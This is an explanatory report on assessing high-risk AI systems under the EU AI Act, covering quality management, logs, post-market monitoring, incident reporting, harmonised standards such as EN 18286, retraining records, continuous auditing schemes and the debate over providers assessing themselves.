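The quality management system consists of the provider's written procedures and the people who carry them out. Article 17 requires it to include procedures for managing modifications, for testing before, during and after development, for handling data and for keeping records. It must also assign responsibilities to managers and staff. For the ward model, an assessor would look for the rule that separates the validator from the engineer, and then for the names of the two people.

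The July amendment adjusted this duty for smaller companies. The quality management system must be proportionate to the provider's size, and small firms can document their AI system on a simplified form that notified bodies must accept. Small firms without partner or linked companies may also meet some of the quality management requirements in a simplified way. Providers must still be as rigorous as compliance requires, so a company with three employees can write a short procedure for approving releases but can't skip the approval.

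Article 12, which the amendment did not change, requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people identify situations that may create a risk or lead to a substantial modification, and must support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. An assessor can test this quickly by picking one of the ward's alerts from last March and checking whether the logs show which model version raised it and from which inputs.

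Six months of logs, the legal minimum, would cover about 26,000 weekly patient records on the ward. Six months is long enough for monitoring but too short for disputes about a retraining, since a family may ask two years later why the model missed a patient. The provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years, and would be wise to copy the logs behind each release decision into the release file, as far as data protection law allows.

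Article 72 requires post-market monitoring that allows the provider to evaluate whether the system still complies. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, so an assessor examines it before the first release. Assessors will find plans harder to compare because the amendment removed the compulsory template. The deadline for the voluntary template is only three months before the duties for Annex III systems begin.

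A good test of a plan is whether a stranger could apply it. If the ward model's sensitivity was 70% last month, for example, the assessor should be able to tell from the plan alone whether that figure required an investigation, who had to start it and by what date. "The provider monitors performance regularly and takes appropriate action" would fail this test.

Article 73 of the AI Act covers serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider generally has 15 days from learning of an incident to report it, ten if someone has died and two for the most widespread cases. For medical devices, the article requires reports only about fundamental rights, because device law has its own reporting system for deaths and injuries. The recruitment software has no parallel system. Its vendor must report under Article 73 if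 it finds that a retrained version has unlawfully discriminated against women.

Retraining can destroy the evidence about an incident. Before informing the authorities, a provider must not investigate by altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Device law contains a similar rule. If a team overwrites the faulty version with a better one, its patients may benefit, but nobody can then reproduce the error. The team should save the old version, its threshold and the inputs before changing anything.

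An assessor can compare these four sources with each other, and will often learn more from a discrepancy between them than from anything in a single file. For example, if the incident file describes a patient the model missed because of a faulty data feed, the logs should show the missing values, the monitoring records should show an alert, and the quality records should show who investigated.

### The standards and their status

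The Act's requirements are general, and harmonised standards are meant to turn them into specific requirements that an engineer can follow and an assessor can check. By early December 2026, one of the standards that matter most for human review was finished.

| Standard | Subject | Related article | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286:2026 | Quality management | 17 | Published, and cited in the Official Journal |
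| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Draft |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | 12 | Draft |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | 14 | Draft |

The letters "pr" mark a draft. The public enquiry on the draft on human oversight ends on 7 October 2026, according to its entry from DIN, the German standards body (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). After an enquiry, the drafters deal with the comments, and the national standards bodies normally hold a formal vote.

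EN 18286 specifies how providers of AI systems in any sector should define, implement and maintain a quality management system. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission had published Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 in the Official Journal. *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Arthur Cox, confirms that the Official Journal cites EN 18286 and calls it the first harmonised standard for the AI Act.

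A standard creates a presumption of conformity once the European Commission cites it, not when the standards bodies publish it. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission first reviews whether the standard accurately reflects the law. A provider that follows a cited standard doesn't have to argue from scratch that its procedures satisfy the law, and an authority that disagrees has to show why. A provider can choose another method, but then it has to justify that method.

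It is slightly unclear whether the presumption of conformity covers Article 17. Article 40, as adopted in 2024, attaches the presumption to the requirements for the AI system itself, and the European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act main document and annexes* likewise describes it for Articles 9 to 15. Article 17 is in the next part of the Act and places a duty on the provider. Arthur Cox nevertheless states that EN 18286 gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17. The 2026 amendment supports that reading, because the new text of Article 40(2) mentions a presumption for both parts. A cautious provider could still keep its own list showing how it meets each item in Article 17.

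CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates the standard's effect by saying that it "changes everything". A company can run an excellent quality management system and still produce a poor model, and the presumption of conformity that EN 18286 gives does not extend to the model's accuracy, its logs or the people who oversee it. EN 18286 also doesn't let a biometrics provider avoid the notified body, because that option depends on standards for the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. The drafts of those standards will therefore affect who assesses the system as well as how.

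Private organisations write these standards, which makes openness important. On 27 November 2026, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026) reported that the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, had asked the Commission to make their development more transparent. Her inquiry also covered how inclusive the process is. Cost is another obstacle. A patients' group that wants to know what counts as adequate oversight of the ward model would have to buy the draft on human oversight, which DIN sells for at least €105.20.

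### The records of one retraining

Suppose the ward model's sensitivity falls because a new drug hides warning signs, and the software company retrains the model with the drug as an extra input. A complete cycle should produce the following records.

| Record | Contents | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring alert | Date, figure, limit and model version | Did the company notice the fall when its plan said it should? |
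| Investigation note | Causes considered, checks made, conclusion | Did someone rule out a faulty feed before ordering a retraining? |
| Change decision | The proposed change and the part of the assessed plan that covers it | Does the existing conformity assessment cover this change? |
| Data list | Patients included and excluded, dates, split between training and testing | Did any test patient also appear in the training data? |
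| Labelling record | Who labelled each case, when, and what they could see | Could the model's own alerts have influenced the labels? |
| Training record | Code version, settings and a fingerprint of the resulting file | Did this procedure really produce the candidate? |
| Test report | Pass marks with the date the team set them, and results for every candidate | Did the team set the pass marks before it saw the results? |
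| Case review | Notes on patients whom only the old version caught | Did a doctor look at the new errors? |
| Validator's report | Tests repeated, data used, disagreements | Did someone independent reach the same result? |
| Signed release | Name, time, reason, remaining risks and fingerprint of the approved file | Who accepted which version, and on what evidence? |

A fingerprint is a short code that software calculates from a file, and any change to the file produces a different code. If the codes in the signed release, in the test report and on the hospital's server all match, the nurses are using the version that the team tested. Without this check, an engineer could fix a bug after the test and install a version nobody had examined.

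In this example, an assessor should look closely at the change decision. The short plan for American hospitals in the previous section did not allow new inputs, and neither would a European plan with the same limits. An assessor who reads only the test report might be satisfied with the sensitivity of 84% and overlook that the company needed to consider whether the new input was a substantial modification.

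The assessor should trace records back from a signed release to check that the evidence behind it exists, and forward from a monitoring alert to check that someone acted on it. A company that investigates only half of its alerts may still have complete files for every version it released, so an assessor who starts only from the releases would miss the alerts that nobody investigated.

The file should also include failed candidates. If the test report covers only the winner, the assessor cannot know whether the team tried two candidates or 20, and the best score of 20 is more likely to be due to luck than the best of two.

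### Whether a procedure exists, was followed and works

These records support different conclusions, and companies often offer one when an assessor needs another. A written rule that a doctor must review new errors proves that the procedure exists. A case review with dates and notes on 25 patients is evidence that somebody followed it. To prove the procedure works, the company would have to show that such reviews catch harmful versions of the system.

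A signed approval proves at most that the approver carried out a step in the procedure. If the approver signed at 17:58 and the software produced the test report at 18:10, the approver can't have reviewed the report before signing, even though the signature is genuine.

For monthly releases, an assessor should check all 12 from the past year instead of a sample. If the validator skipped one, a random sample of three releases has a 25% chance of including it, and a sample of six has a 50% chance. Checking that each file is complete takes little time, and software can do most of it. The assessor can then read two or three files closely.

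Evidence that the procedure works is harder to find. One source is a test of whether the procedure catches faulty versions planted in it. The assessor can also use the company's existing records to compare the sensitivity each test report predicted with the sensitivity that version achieved in its first months of use. If the tests are fair, the live figure should be lower about half the time. If it is lower for 11 or more of 12 releases, chance is an unlikely explanation, because fair tests would produce that result only 0.3% of the time.

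The assessor must first correct for treatment, or every release could look like a failure. New drift after each release could also lower the live figures. Even so, a company whose tests repeatedly overestimate live performance needs to find out why, and its approvers should trust the test reports less until it does.

The absence of incidents is weak evidence that the design works. A hospital might have had no serious incident because the release gate works, because no harmful version reached the gate, or because nobody connected a death with the model. An assessor can partly tell these explanations apart by asking how the hospital looks for missed patients.

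### Periodic audits and continuous checks

Annex VII requires a notified body to audit the quality management system periodically after certifying a system. *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment*, a paper from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, puts the usual interval between audits at six to twelve months and argues that this is too long for machine learning.

If audits are yearly, a fault that begins at a random time lasts six months on average before an auditor arrives. If the fault were a ten-point fall in the ward model's sensitivity, 130 more patients would be missed in that time. Monitoring should catch such a fall much sooner. But monitoring measures the model, so it raises no alert when the validator stops repeating the tests. With monthly releases, about six versions would reach patients without validation before an auditor discovered the lapse.

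Fraunhofer's method has two phases. In the first, the company identifies the system's risks, turns them into measurable quality requirements and sets up the collection of evidence. In the second, software continuously gathers evidence such as datasets, model parameters, test results and measures of robustness, and converts it to a common format. An outside auditor's software compares the evidence with the requirements and sends reports to an authority, which decides whether to issue or revoke the certificate. Fraunhofer gives no results from trying the method.

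A common format lets the outside auditor assess the evidence independently. But the evidence still comes from the provider's own systems, so a provider that leaves out inconvenient records would mislead a continuous audit just as it would a yearly one. A direct feed of outcome counts from the hospital would make the audit harder to mislead.

An authority that uses continuous measurements to decide whether to revoke a certificate also needs more than a single week's data. Suppose the requirement is a sensitivity of at least 77% and the ward model's true sensitivity stays at 80%. With 50 deteriorating patients a week, the measured sensitivity would fall below 77% by chance in about three weeks out of ten. If the authority acted on single weeks, it would revoke a sound model's certificate within a month or so.

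Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, propose a more elaborate scheme, designed mainly for autonomous robots. Certification defines a region of acceptable states, *B*. If *S*(*t*) is the system's state at time *t*, its deviation is the distance to the nearest point of that region:

Δ(*t*) = inf ‖*S*(*t*) − *b*‖, taken over all *b* in *B*

A system inside the region has a deviation of zero. If its deviation exceeds an agreed tolerance, this triggers a response that the certifier set in advance, such as restricting the system's tasks or evaluating it again.

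A single distance is hard to calculate for the ward. Suppose the region requires a sensitivity of at least 77% and at most 80 false alerts a week, and the model now has a sensitivity of 75% and produces 85 false alerts a week. The ordinary formula gives √(2² + 5²), or 5.4. The five extra false alerts contribute most of that, although the two-point shortfall in sensitivity means one more missed patient every week. Someone has to decide how many false alerts equal one missed patient before the result is meaningful. Eide and Holt concede that nobody can observe the deviation as one number, and recommend tracking several substitute measures.

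Their treatment of a changing environment is more useful. If the model itself deviates, the certifier restricts or re-evaluates it. If the environment has changed from the one in the certification tests, the old reference is no longer valid, so the certifier should recertify the system for the new conditions or redefine where it may operate. If the share of patients over 75 on the ward rose from 20% to 35%, this rule would raise the question of whether the original test patients still represent the ward. That is a good question, but full recertification would be excessive if the model performs equally well for older patients.

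ARC-2 also bases a system's permissions on its worst confirmed behaviour instead of its average. If it simply used the worst reading, every system would eventually lose permissions over a false one, such as a reading from a faulty sensor. If one reading in 100 is false, there is a 63% chance of at least one false reading in 100 weekly readings. Eide and Holt therefore set a bad reading aside until a second observation or proof of its origin confirms it. Any confirmed failure then becomes a compulsory test in the next certification. The ward's provider could adopt this rule at once by adding every confirmed type of missed patient to the tests for future versions.

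Another of their rules covers qualities that assessors can't measure consistently. Their example, which uses hypothetical figures, is a robot that helps patients out of wheelchairs. If two raters disagree too much about whether the robot treats a patient with dignity, the certification test excludes that quality and a person has to supervise it during use. The rule prevents false precision, but it leaves the hardest judgements to a supervisor who may disagree with colleagues as much as the raters did.

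Governance-as-Code provides the better evidence for software checks, as it matched the findings of a manual audit on two commercial systems. Fraunhofer's method and ARC-2 would need a similar comparison, preferably on systems with faults that the auditors didn't know about beforehand.

Software is good at checking whether a team followed its procedure. For every release, it can confirm that the validator's report exists and predates the signature, and that the fingerprints match. It cannot judge whether 77% was a sensible pass mark, whether the labelling doctor was right about a treated patient, or whether the validator felt free to disagree with the manager. An approver can meet a rule requiring a written reason of at least 50 words by pasting in last month's. Yearly audits should therefore continue, but the auditors could leave the completeness checks to software and spend their time interviewing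 the approver and reading patients' notes.

### Providers that assess themselves

The most common criticism of internal control is that it lets providers assess their own compliance. Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021) made this criticism of the Commission's original proposal in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*. They interpreted the proposal as a plan for a Europe-wide system of AI auditing and thought it a good starting point, but called for stronger institutional safeguards around internal checks and verifiable criteria in place of vague concepts. The final Act kept internal control for most Annex III uses. The standards partly provide such criteria, although most of the standards aren't finished.

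Defenders of internal control argue that the provider's engineers know the model better than any outside assessor, and that an outside assessment takes money and months that a small company may not have. Outside assessors are also in short supply. The 2026 amendment cites delays in setting up the national authorities, and a notified body must be designated for the particular types of AI it assesses. If every recruitment tool also needed an outside assessment, medical devices such as the ward model would wait longer for theirs.

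Outside assessment isn't automatically independent or consistent either. The provider usually chooses and pays the notified body, which gives that body a reason to be lenient. NSF's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977* (2026) explains that the Commission had to adopt uniform rules for medical device assessors because different assessors had interpreted the requirements on quotations, deadlines and recertification differently.

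One arrangement in the amendment weakens the link between provider and assessor. The Commission's AI Office is now responsible for the outside assessment of certain systems, such as those a company builds on its own general-purpose model, but not of medical devices. The Commission entrusts the work to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf even though the provider pays. Other high-risk systems could use the same arrangement.

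The reply about cost justifies letting providers do the first assessment, but not leaving them unchecked afterwards. The criticism is strongest for systems whose errors stay hidden from the people they harm, such as the recruitment software, which has no outside assessor. An applicant it wrongly rejects receives only an email, and neither the applicant nor the vendor may ever learn of the mistake. The ward model has an outside assessor, even though its missed alerts are easier to trace because a patient's deterioration is in the medical record.

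Inspections after release could reduce this problem at a moderate cost. If an authority inspected a random 5% of self-assessed systems each year, each system would have a 23% chance of being inspected at least once in five years. That is probably too low to deter a careless vendor unless the penalties are heavy, so the authority should also choose some targets by risk, starting with vendors that retrain often and have never refused a candidate. A vendor can do part of this itself by paying an outside auditor to choose and read two release files a year.
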